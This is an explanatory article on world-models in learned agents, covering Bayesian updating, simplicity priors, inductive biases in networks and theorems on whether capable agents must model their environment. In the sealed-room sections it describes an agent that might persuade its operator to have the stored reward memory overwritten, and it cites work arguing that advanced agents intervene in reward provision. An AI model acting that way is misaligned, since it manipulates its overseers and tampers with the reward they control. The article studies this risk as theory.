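# Simple and complex world-models in learned agents, and effects outside their environment

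## How does a learned agent form beliefs about what its actions do?

A learned agent is a computer program that pursues a goal and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include game-playing networks, learned robot controllers and assistants built on large language models. To act well, such a program needs some way to predict the effects of its actions, and whatever supplies those predictions is usually called a world-model. Training data rarely single out one world-model. Models that give the same predictions about everything in the past can differ about actions the agent has never tried, including actions that affect people and machines far from the setting in which it learned. It matters to both learning theory and AI safety which model the agent ends up with, and what happens when that model leaves out part of the world.

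The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback. At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far.

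Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer's program acts by printing text on a screen. The operator reads the text and types a reply, which is the program's observation, and a score between 0 and 1, which is its reward. No information leaves the room while the door is shut. Opening the door ends the episode, a bounded period of interaction after which the rewards are final and the task restarts. If the operator opens the door early, every remaining step of that episode earns a reward of 0.

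A policy is a function that takes the history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. A world-model is a function that takes the history and a proposed action and returns a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The true environment is a function of the same form, so a world-model is a guess at the environment. Cohen and colleagues treat the world-model as a black box. It has to produce the right probabilities, but its internals don't have to resemble a map of the room or a picture of the operator.

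Other writers use the term "world model" more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that it is used for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that no model has to reproduce every detail of its subject. A weather model covers the parts of the atmosphere that matter for the forecast. For an agent, the parts that matter are those that affect its observations and reward, which raises the question of what its model can leave out.

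### Explicit and implicit models

Some agents, called model-based, have a separate component for prediction. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns a model of its environment, tries out sequences of moves inside that model, and chooses actions by their predicted long-run results. A model-free agent has no such component. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the network outputs, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This training does not require the agent to predict the next observation.

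An agent trained without an explicit world-model can still form one in its weights. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such a model in an agent that had learned Sokoban from 250 million steps of play. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One bad push can make a level unsolvable, so a good player has to look ahead. The researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes trained only on the board, so the network was computing something about the future that the board did not show directly. Across the whole grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The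 agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and dropped some that turned out to be infeasible. The researchers could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan by altering this internal activity.

That last step matters most because a network can carry information that it never uses. The result concerns one small, fully visible game without chance events, and the probes recovered the agent's plans and their effects on boxes, which is less than a complete simulator of Sokoban. There is a mathematical proof on the separate question of whether every sufficiently capable agent must contain a model (How much of its environment must a capable agent model?).

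Whether an agent's world-model is explicit or implicit affects what it means to say that the agent "believes" something about its actions. With an explicit model, one can in principle query the predictive component directly. With an implicit model, the claim is partly shorthand for saying that the weights produce the actions a planner with that belief would choose.

### One cycle of a Bayesian agent

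Theorists usually work with an idealised agent that keeps its beliefs in the open. It starts with a list of candidate world-models and gives each a prior weight, a positive number, with all the weights adding up to 1. Typically simpler models get more (Why prefer the simplest model that fits the data?). Each model then assigns a probability to what the agent sees and how it is rewarded, and the agent revises the weights by Bayes' rule:

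w(model | history) ∝ w(model) × P(history | model)

The left-hand side is the posterior weight. The last factor is the probability the model assigned to the observations and rewards that occurred, given the agent's actions. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. Only the observations and rewards count as evidence, not the agent's choice of actions, because every model is conditioned on the same actions.

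As an example of the rule, suppose the program in the room has two models of its operator, each with prior weight 0.5, and that scores are either high or low. In the first model, the operator likes length, so a long answer earns a high score with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.3. In the second, length makes no difference, and any answer earns a high score with probability 0.5. The program prints a long answer and gets a high score. Multiplying each model's weight by the probability of that score under the model gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which rescale to about 0.62 and 0.38. The program then prints another long answer and gets a low score. The probability of a low score is 0.2 under the first model and 0.5 under the second, so the weights become about 0.39 and 0.61.

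The agent then chooses a plan, meaning a policy for the rest of the episode. A world-model implies an expected reward for each plan, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, each weighted by its probability. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected reward. When it has several possible models, there are two common ways to do this. The agent of Cohen and colleagues takes the single most probable model at the start of each episode and plans as if it were true. AIXI, an idealised agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, averages over all its models by weight. The two methods can lead to different choices even in the toy case. The most probable model is now the one on which length is irrelevant, so an agent that uses only that model has no reason to prefer long answers. The average still favours them, with a 0.62 chance of a high score against 0.42 for a short answer.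 An unlikely model can therefore influence an averaging agent, but it has no effect on the other kind of agent unless it becomes the most probable.

No real system runs this procedure in full. AIXI, whose list contains every computable environment, is uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store even one exact hypothesis about the whole of it. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true hypothesis is on the list.

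Neural networks approximate an ideal Bayesian agent, some of them closely. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on families of prediction tasks and bandit tasks, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved much like an exact Bayesian agent, and their internal computations were similar enough that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

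Language models have a more mixed record. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave several of them invented protein-classification problems, with the prior and all relevant probability distributions stated in the prompt. Models that had to answer at once strayed far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. On average, they ended with over 30 percentage points less weight on the right answer than an exact Bayesian calculator that chose its own experiments. Models that could first write out their reasoning came close to exact on the simple version. On a harder version, for which no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with reasoning alone, and in some cases the models reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the calculator. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic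 Play?* (2026) reports measurements showing that language models revise their beliefs in roughly Bayesian fashion at first but less so as an interaction goes on, which matters for long tasks.

These tests measure how well a network updates during a task, and the protein problems even supply the hypotheses. During training, however, the network is not given a list of world-models, and the procedure that adjusts its weights does not calculate posteriors. The Bayesian agent is still a useful reference point because it separates what the data support from what the learner favoured before it saw any data, which training mixes together.

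### Two models of one score

That separation matters when the program in the sealed room has to predict its own reward. The operator types a score and the computer stores it. Cohen and colleagues observe that this allows two world-models.

On the local model, the reward is the number the operator types. Nothing outside the room can affect it, because the operator types every score for the episode before the door opens. On the wide model, the reward is the number held in the computer's memory. People can physically alter that memory, so an event outside the room could still change the program's reward after the operator has left.

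The difference matters because of how the designers meant the room to work. The program is myopic, meaning it cares only about reward within the current episode, and it cannot influence the outside world until that episode is over. If it plans with the local model, influence outside the room is worth nothing to it, and its best plan is to give answers the operator will score highly. If it plans with the wide model, it may prefer to print something that leads the operator, once outside, to start a process that ends with someone overwriting the stored scores with 1s.

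As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the typed number and the stored number have always matched, so both models fit the whole history equally well (see "Why can past data fail to separate two models?"). Their predictions differ only for an action the program has never taken.

Learning theorists describe this as the gap between on-policy and off-policy prediction. On-policy prediction concerns what follows the actions an agent takes, and off-policy prediction concerns what would follow the actions it does not take. In the room, "what score will I get for answering this question as I usually do?" is an on-policy question, and the program has plenty of evidence about it. "What score would I get if I talked the operator into having the memory changed?" is an off-policy question, and the program has no evidence about it. Leike gives the general rule that an agent that learns well comes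 to predict the value of its own policy, but generally not the value of actions it leaves untried, since it never receives evidence about them. In *Exploration Potential* (2016), Leike concludes that such an agent's model need not converge to the truth, and that the agent may never learn the value of the best available policy. The error can also persist because an agent that wrongly expects little from some action avoids it, and so never makes the observation that would correct the mistake.

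The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. If the agent occasionally takes an action, that action becomes on-policy and the agent's predictions about it improve. Here, the agent would have to try tampering with the reward record, which the designers want to prevent. Never trying it also has a drawback. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent may conclude that what satisfied its overseers was the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this.

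The data do not determine which of the two models the agent will adopt, so the choice must depend on other factors, such as a preference for simple models or limits on computing time and memory. An agent with the local model has no motive to affect anything outside the room, but its answers can still do so, because the operator may act on them after leaving. The agent does not take these effects into account when it calculates its answers.

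## Why prefer the simplest model that fits the data?

When several world-models fit the same history, most learning theorists favour the simplest, a preference called Occam's razor. This preference is not enough by itself, because the simplest possible model treats every outcome as equally likely and so predicts nothing, while a long enough model can fit any history exactly by listing it. A learner therefore has to weigh simplicity against accuracy, and information theory provides a way to do this by measuring both in bits.

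### Bits for the model and bits for the data

Imagine a sender who wants to transmit a record of observations to someone who has not seen them. The sender first describes a model and then uses it to compress the record. An efficient code gives short code words to likely events. If the model assigns an event probability p, the event costs −log₂ p bits, so an event with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and an event with probability 1/8 costs 3. The length of the whole message is

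total bits = L(model) − log₂ P(data | model)

Here L(model) is the description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the model. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data once the receiver has the model. A more complicated model is worth having only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to the description. Minimum description length and minimum message length are two closely related methods for choosing the model with the smallest total. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) applies minimum message length to programs that learn logical rules from examples.

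Bayes' rule leads to the same sum. It multiplies a model's prior weight by the probability of the data given the model, and −log₂ of that product is −log₂ w(model) − log₂ P(data | model). If the prior weight is 2^(−L(model)), so that each extra bit of description halves it, this sum equals the message length. The model with the shortest message therefore has the highest posterior weight. *Statistical Inference of a canonical dictionary of protein substructural fragments* (2013) uses this equivalence to find recurring building blocks in proteins.

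The two methods can reach different conclusions if the learner has some other prior. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a source that has produced only zeros. Choosing the shortest message leads to the hypothesis that the source always produces zeros. A Bayesian who began with enough confidence that the source was a fair coin will still conclude that the coin is fair and the run was luck.

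### A prior over all programs

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff extended this prior to every model that a computer can run. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips. A particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). *Algorithmic Information Theory* defines the Solomonoff probability of a string x as the chance that the output of this machine starts with x:

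M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output starts with x

The next symbol is then a with probability M(xa) / M(x). Every program that reproduces the data so far contributes to the prediction, and short programs contribute most. AIXI, the idealised agent from the previous section, uses a prior of this kind over environments.

If a learner averages over models in this way, its total log loss on any sequence exceeds model i's by at most −log₂ w(i) bits, where w(i) is the weight of model i. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves this in one line. The probability that the average gives the data is a sum, and one term is w(i) times the probability that model i gives the data, so the sum can't be smaller than that term. Taking negative logarithms gives the bound. If the best model has a description length of 500 bits, the learner's total loss is at most about 500 bits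 more than that model's, however long the sequence runs.

No computer can carry out the full calculation, and an argument that Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it. Practical learners can therefore only approximate the ideal. Some theoretical priors also penalise running time or memory (Does simplicity favour leaving out the outside world?).

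### Overfitting and flexible models

A model with many adjustable parts can fit the accidents of a small sample along with the underlying pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* shows a Weibull distribution, a curve that can lean to either side, fitting data from a normal distribution better than the normal distribution itself. Small samples are often slightly lopsided by chance, and the more flexible Weibull curve can lean to match them.

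Bayes' rule penalises this flexibility even if two models have equally long descriptions. Suppose ten coin tosses come up heads six times. A model on which the coin is fair gives that exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A second model allows any bias, with all biases equally likely. Its best setting, a bias of 0.6, fits better than the fair coin, with a probability of about 1/837. But the model does not specify that bias in advance, so its probability for the sequence is the average over all biases. That average is only 1/2,310, so the data favour the fair coin by more than two to one. The flexibility helps when the results are further from even. With nine heads, the flexible model gives the sequence a probability of 1/110, and the data favour it by about nine to one.

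### How long a simpler model can hold out

Suppose model B is 20 bits longer than model A, and both predict an event that occurs with probability 0.9 at each step. B assigns it the correct probability of 0.9, and A assigns it 0.8. Under the prior above, B starts with about a millionth of A's weight.

Each time the event occurs, B encodes it more cheaply than A by log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 0.170 bits. Each time it fails to occur, B pays 1 bit more, because B gave the failure a probability of 0.1 and A gave it 0.2. B's average gain per observation is

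0.9 × 0.170 − 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.053 bits

B therefore makes up its 20-bit disadvantage after roughly 378 observations. After 100 observations, A typically still has about 27,000 times the weight of B, but after 1,000 the odds favour B by about 8 billion to one. Chance can easily move the crossover by a hundred observations in either direction. An agent that plans with only its most probable model would act on the wrong probability until the crossover, then change its behaviour rather suddenly.

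The number of observations B needs to catch up with A depends far more on the size of A's error than on B's length. B would need only about 38 observations if A had put the probability at 0.5, but more than 26,000 if A had put it at 0.89. If two models make the same predictions about everything the agent observes, as the local and wide models of the sealed room can, the longer model gains nothing from each observation and never catches up. The prior alone then determines which model is preferred, however much data the agent collects (Why can past data fail to separate two models?).

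### Do trained networks favour simple functions?

The usual training of a neural network does not measure description length. A large network can fit its training data without error in a huge number of ways, most of which would do badly on new data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues looked for a hidden preference for simplicity that would explain why networks usually find a solution that does well on new data.

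The researchers used functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 possible settings of seven binary inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The resulting frequencies act as the network's prior, which is what it tends to compute before it has seen any data. To measure each function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers as a string and used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a standard method that exploits repeated patterns. A function's frequency fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity on this measure.

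That rate of decline matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the preference were weaker, the many complicated functions would together outweigh the few simple ones. In this network the decline and the growth nearly cancelled, so each level of complexity started with a similar total weight.

To test whether the bias matters for learning, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They trained both versions of the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than guessing on the rest. The network with the strong bias did well on simple targets. The network with the weaker bias did much worse, although its simplest functions were still about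 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Both did poorly on very complicated targets. The researchers could also predict the complexity of the trained networks' solutions quite closely by multiplying the measured prior by how well functions of each complexity fit the data.

Fully connected networks trained on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects behaved similarly. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution shifted the prior towards complicated functions and worsened performance on new images. These networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so the explanation for them rests on their resemblance to the small case. All the networks were classifiers, which take no actions. The results show that ordinary training can favour simple functions, but they don't directly show which model of its own effects an agent will learn.

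### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A network might also predict accurately without finding the rule that a physicist would call simplest. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a short law, which states that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also found Newton's law.

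A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next position of each planet from simulations of 10 million solar systems. It had 109 million parameters and a training set of 20 billion tokens, the discrete units in which it read the coordinates. Its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

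The team then trained the network further on small amounts of data about related quantities. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should learn these easily and generalise correctly. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best summarised the network's force predictions. Each of five samples gave a different, nonsensical formula. One contained only the cosine of a cosine of one body's mass, and left out distance. A comparison model given the true masses, velocities and relative positions recovered Newton's law every time.

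In a related result, networks trained on records of the board game Othello usually predicted legal moves. But when researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the wrong boards they produced often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had kept what the training task required, much as a value-equivalent model keeps only what an agent needs to predict reward (How much of its environment must a capable agent model?).

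*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to how the network read positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The network began training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from its token representations reached an R² of only 0.86. Without a good representation of space, a network can hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

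Liu and colleagues instead fed a transformer continuous coordinates, and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. The transformer now learned ellipses. When it had the last 100 positions as input, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When it had only the last two positions, which are all that Newton's equations require, it encoded the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

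The network that fitted ellipses predicted future positions better because a curve drawn through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. The training objective therefore did not favor Newton's law, and the network's design determined which accurate model it found. These readings show what information the network contained, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a network extends what it has learned to new tasks. A network that passes the first test may fail the second. Both studies are compatible with a preference for simplicity in networks, provided that "simple" means easy for a particular network to express. Newton's law is short in the notation of physics, but a network that represents space as thousands of unrelated symbols has no short way to express it.

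### Simple in which language?

The same problem arises for description length in general. In the example with A and B, someone could design a programming language in which B is a single built-in command and A needs a long program, so a preference for shorter descriptions would favor B from the start.

The usual reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Any universal language can run programs written in another by using a translator of fixed length, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that the choice matters only for short sequences, and matters even less if the learner starts with a lot of background knowledge. Sterkenburg objects that the constant has no upper limit, because for any given sequence one can choose two languages whose description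 lengths differ by as much as one likes.

For agents, the reply fails in a more basic way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that a bad choice of universal machine can fix an agent's behaviour permanently. They start from any computable policy, however poor, and add an environment to the agent's list of models. This environment behaves exactly like the agent's ordinary mixture of models as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent deviates, every later reward is 0. The machine that defines the prior gives this environment a very short program, and therefore a large weight.

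Suppose the punishing environment has about 99% of the weight and values run from 0 to 1. Any deviation is then worth less than 0.01 to the agent, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probabilities to everything that happens, so its observations never change the weights. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With such a prior, AIXI could keep predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

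The flaw can be small when measured in bits. In this example, the bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to run any program of the original machine. A learner that only predicts quickly overcomes a 7-bit bias, but an agent never does, because the evidence it would need is off-policy. Leike and Hutter suggest treating machines like this as unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, which failed because the ranking procedure has no stable solution.

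Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a model at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if that model were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent that approaches the best achievable performance on average, but it must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also note that a strictly myopic agent, which cares only about the current step's reward, still learns to predict sequences under a dogmatic prior, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

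### Is the argument for simplicity circular?

Sterkenburg objects to using Solomonoff's theory to justify Occam's razor. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern and favours simple hypotheses, but Sterkenburg argues that its preference for simplicity does not explain why it learns. Its loss is guaranteed to be bounded as long as every model has some positive weight. A prior that ranked models in some other order would give the same kind of guarantee, with different constants. The weights must eventually shrink, since infinitely many of them have to add up to no more than 1, but any particular model of moderate length can still rank above a shorter one.

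The advice to prefer simple hypotheses rules nothing out until someone says how to measure simplicity. Every computable predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so each favours simplicity in some sense. The substantive assumption about the world is the choice of measure, and an argument that takes the measure for granted assumes what it is meant to justify. Approximating Solomonoff prediction doesn't avoid this problem, because different computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions, even with unlimited data (Neth 2022, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*). In settings less general than a universal machine, some simple patterns are also improbable, according to *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022), which somewhat weakens the case for preferring simple hypotheses but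 doesn't overturn it.

Sterkenburg applies this to the work of Mingard and colleagues. He writes that the match between networks and one popular compression method is interesting, but that calling it an approximation to a universal prior adds little. The useful question is which kinds of data this bias suits.

Ard Louis, one of Mingard's co-authors, takes a similar position. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) respond to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who had argued that a learner restricted to the most complicated hypotheses would do as well as one restricted to the simplest. They reply that there is often no most complicated hypothesis, and that such a learner cannot ensure that its candidates include the true one. Because complexity has a minimum of zero, a learner can start with the simplest hypotheses and keep raising the limit until they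 include the true one. They consider this a practical reason to start with simple hypotheses, but agree that it is no reason to think them more likely to be true. No learner beats random guessing when averaged over every possible target function, but simplicity helps because much real data has a structure that makes it compressible.

A simplicity prior is therefore better evidence of what the program in the sealed room will come to believe than of what is true. The people who run the room need to know which bias the program's training produces, whether or not that bias is philosophically defensible.

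### Short hypotheses and weak ones

Another objection is that learners need a bias, but not one towards short descriptions. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes that a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still giving correct answers on the known examples. A hypothesis here is a set of basic statements that must all hold, and its weakness is the number of more complete descriptions compatible with it. A short hypothesis can be strong, as with "All things are blue crabs", which excludes nearly everything.

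Bennett proves that choosing the weakest hypothesis maximises the chance of being right on a larger task, if all tasks are equally likely. A weaker hypothesis leaves more cases open, so it can be right on more of the possible larger tasks. A small constructed example shows that the weakest hypothesis is not always the shortest. Two hypotheses fit the examples given. One consists of a single statement and is compatible with two complete descriptions, while the other consists of two statements and is compatible with four, which makes it weaker even though it is longer.

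Bennett compared the rules by having a program learn binary addition and multiplication from some of the 16 possible combinations of input bits. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen hypothesis was correct for all 16.

| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
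| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

With six examples of addition, the difference between the success rates of the weakest and shortest hypotheses was well within the margin of error. With more examples, the weakest succeeded at least twice as often.

*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) reports another comparison of the two rules, in randomly generated toy environments with 32 to 64 states. The rules picked different hypotheses in about 31% of tasks. When all extensions of the task were equally likely, weakness was always the best choice, as the proof requires. The shortest hypothesis fell short of it by 13.0 bits on average, which lowers the odds of generalising by a factor of about 8,000. The results are more informative when some extensions were likelier than others, because the proof does not cover that case. There, weakness fell short of the best choice by 0.2 bits on average,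 and simplicity by 7.3 bits.

These experiments test a narrow version of simplicity. Bennett measures length by counting the statements in a hypothesis, which is a much cruder measure than the length of the shortest program, and he built the 2026 tasks so that a short rule and a weaker, longer one would fit the same training data. Preferring weaker models can also conflict with minimizing the two-part message, because a model that leaves many outcomes open usually has to give each one a lower probability, so encoding the data takes more bits. Weakness is therefore better suited to tasks where a rule must permit the right decisions than to tasks where a model must predict what happens next.

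Bennett argues that weakness has the advantage of not depending on the language used to write a hypothesis. This is true when rewording leaves the set of possible descriptions unchanged. But weakness is the number of descriptions, in a chosen vocabulary, that a hypothesis leaves open, so changing the vocabulary can change which hypothesis is weakest.

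## How much of its environment must a capable agent model?

A bias towards simple models affects which model an agent learns when several would serve it equally well, so its effect depends on how much of the environment the agent's tasks require it to model. Two lines of work give different but compatible answers, because they make different assumptions about how many goals the agent has to serve. One proves that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have encoded an accurate model of its environment. The other proves that an agent with a single task can plan perfectly with a model that is wrong about everything the task doesn't depend on.

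### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that sufficiently general agents must contain an internal model of their environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that a machine could act intelligently without any internal representation, by reacting to what it senses, because the world is its own best model.

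The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. A fixed table gives the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other by some sequence of actions. In this setting, a world-model is an estimate of the table.

The agent receives goals instead of rewards. The simplest goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and a goal's depth is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot must either complete a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

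For any such agent that acts deterministically, the policy alone fixes an estimate P̂ of every entry in the table, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An outsider without access to the agent's weights can compute this estimate by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first. Suppose a robot can press a button that releases a parcel with unknown probability P. The outsider asks the robot to turn left or right and then press the button 50 times. The robot meets the goal if it turns left and gets at most k parcels, or if it turns right and gets more than k. The button works the same way in both cases, so the robot's only decision is which way to turn.

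A competent robot turns right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches at the median number of parcels, which is close to 50P. If the robot first turns left when k reaches 15, the estimate of P is 14.5/50, or 0.29. A less competent robot may switch a little early or late, because near the median the wrong choice is only slightly less likely to work.

Each press adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the outcome, so together with the first turn this goal has depth 101. If P is 0.5 and the agent is flawless (δ = 0), the bound at that depth is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. At depth 1,001 it falls to about 0.02. Greater depth can make up for poor performance, so an agent with only a tenth of the best achievable success rate at depth 1,001 still has an error of at most about 0.07.

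The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound for a flawless agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet all the theorem's requirements.

The result is less surprising than its title suggests, since each either-or goal amounts to a question about one entry in the table. An agent that answers all of these questions well must have the information in some form. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their result is still stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often quoted as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. They point out that a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a "model" under the older theorem.

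The researchers tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then estimated the table from the agents' choices alone. The mean errors are listed below.

| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
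| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped little when the agent knew little, because a more precise question can't extract knowledge the agent lacks. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate. All the agents planned with an explicit model built from their experience, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour, but not that training without an explicit model would produce one. The Sokoban network studied by Bush and colleagues is better evidence on that question.

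### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative for goals of depth 1. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues considered an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, but is not guaranteed to be competent at longer ones. They prove that such an agent's policy places no limits on any entry in the table.

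An agent's one-step choices show only that the chosen action is at least as good as the others. If an agent that wants a lamp to light presses button A instead of button B, their chances of lighting it might be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. The chances might also be equal, since either choice would then be optimal. Every pattern of one-step choices is therefore compatible with all actions having the same chance of success, and an observer can't tell where between 0 and 1 that chance lies. A longer goal adds information because it makes the agent weigh one probability against combinations of others.

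This agent is more strictly myopic than the program in the sealed room, which optimizes for reward until the end of its episode. An episode can contain many exchanges with the operator, and an early answer can affect later scores. The program may therefore need a good model of how the conversation develops, and this theorem does not show that it can do without one.

### Random choices and hidden states

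A real agent often chooses at random and rarely sees the full state of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For randomised agents, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always has at least half the best chance of success, yet its choices give no information about its environment. The new bound is also looser. For a flawless agent and P = 0.5, it is about 0.11 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 1,001.

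Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The original proof uses goals that list every sequence of outcomes with the right number of successes, and 50 presses can produce trillions of them. The new proof compares just two sequences, such as one success against s failures in a row. If the button works with probability 0.2, seven failures in a row have probability 0.21 and eight have probability 0.17. A flawless agent will therefore bet on the failures when s is 7 and on the single success when s is 8. An observer can infer from these two choices that P, the probability of success, lies between about 0.188 and 0.203.

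The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, but Cifuentes still defines the goals in terms of the hidden states. When the agent can't tell where it is, wandering at random is optimal for either option, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually press the button often enough. Its only real decision is the first move, which requires knowing the hidden probability. It might achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes leaves open how much one could recover in that case, and notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

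### Accurate in places

The theorem assumes a single failure rate for all goals up to a given depth, but few agents perform that evenly across goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any fixed failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that always acts the same way given the same state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They instead examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. If the agent does well on these goals, its implied estimate of the transition must be accurate, even if its estimates of other transitions are wrong.

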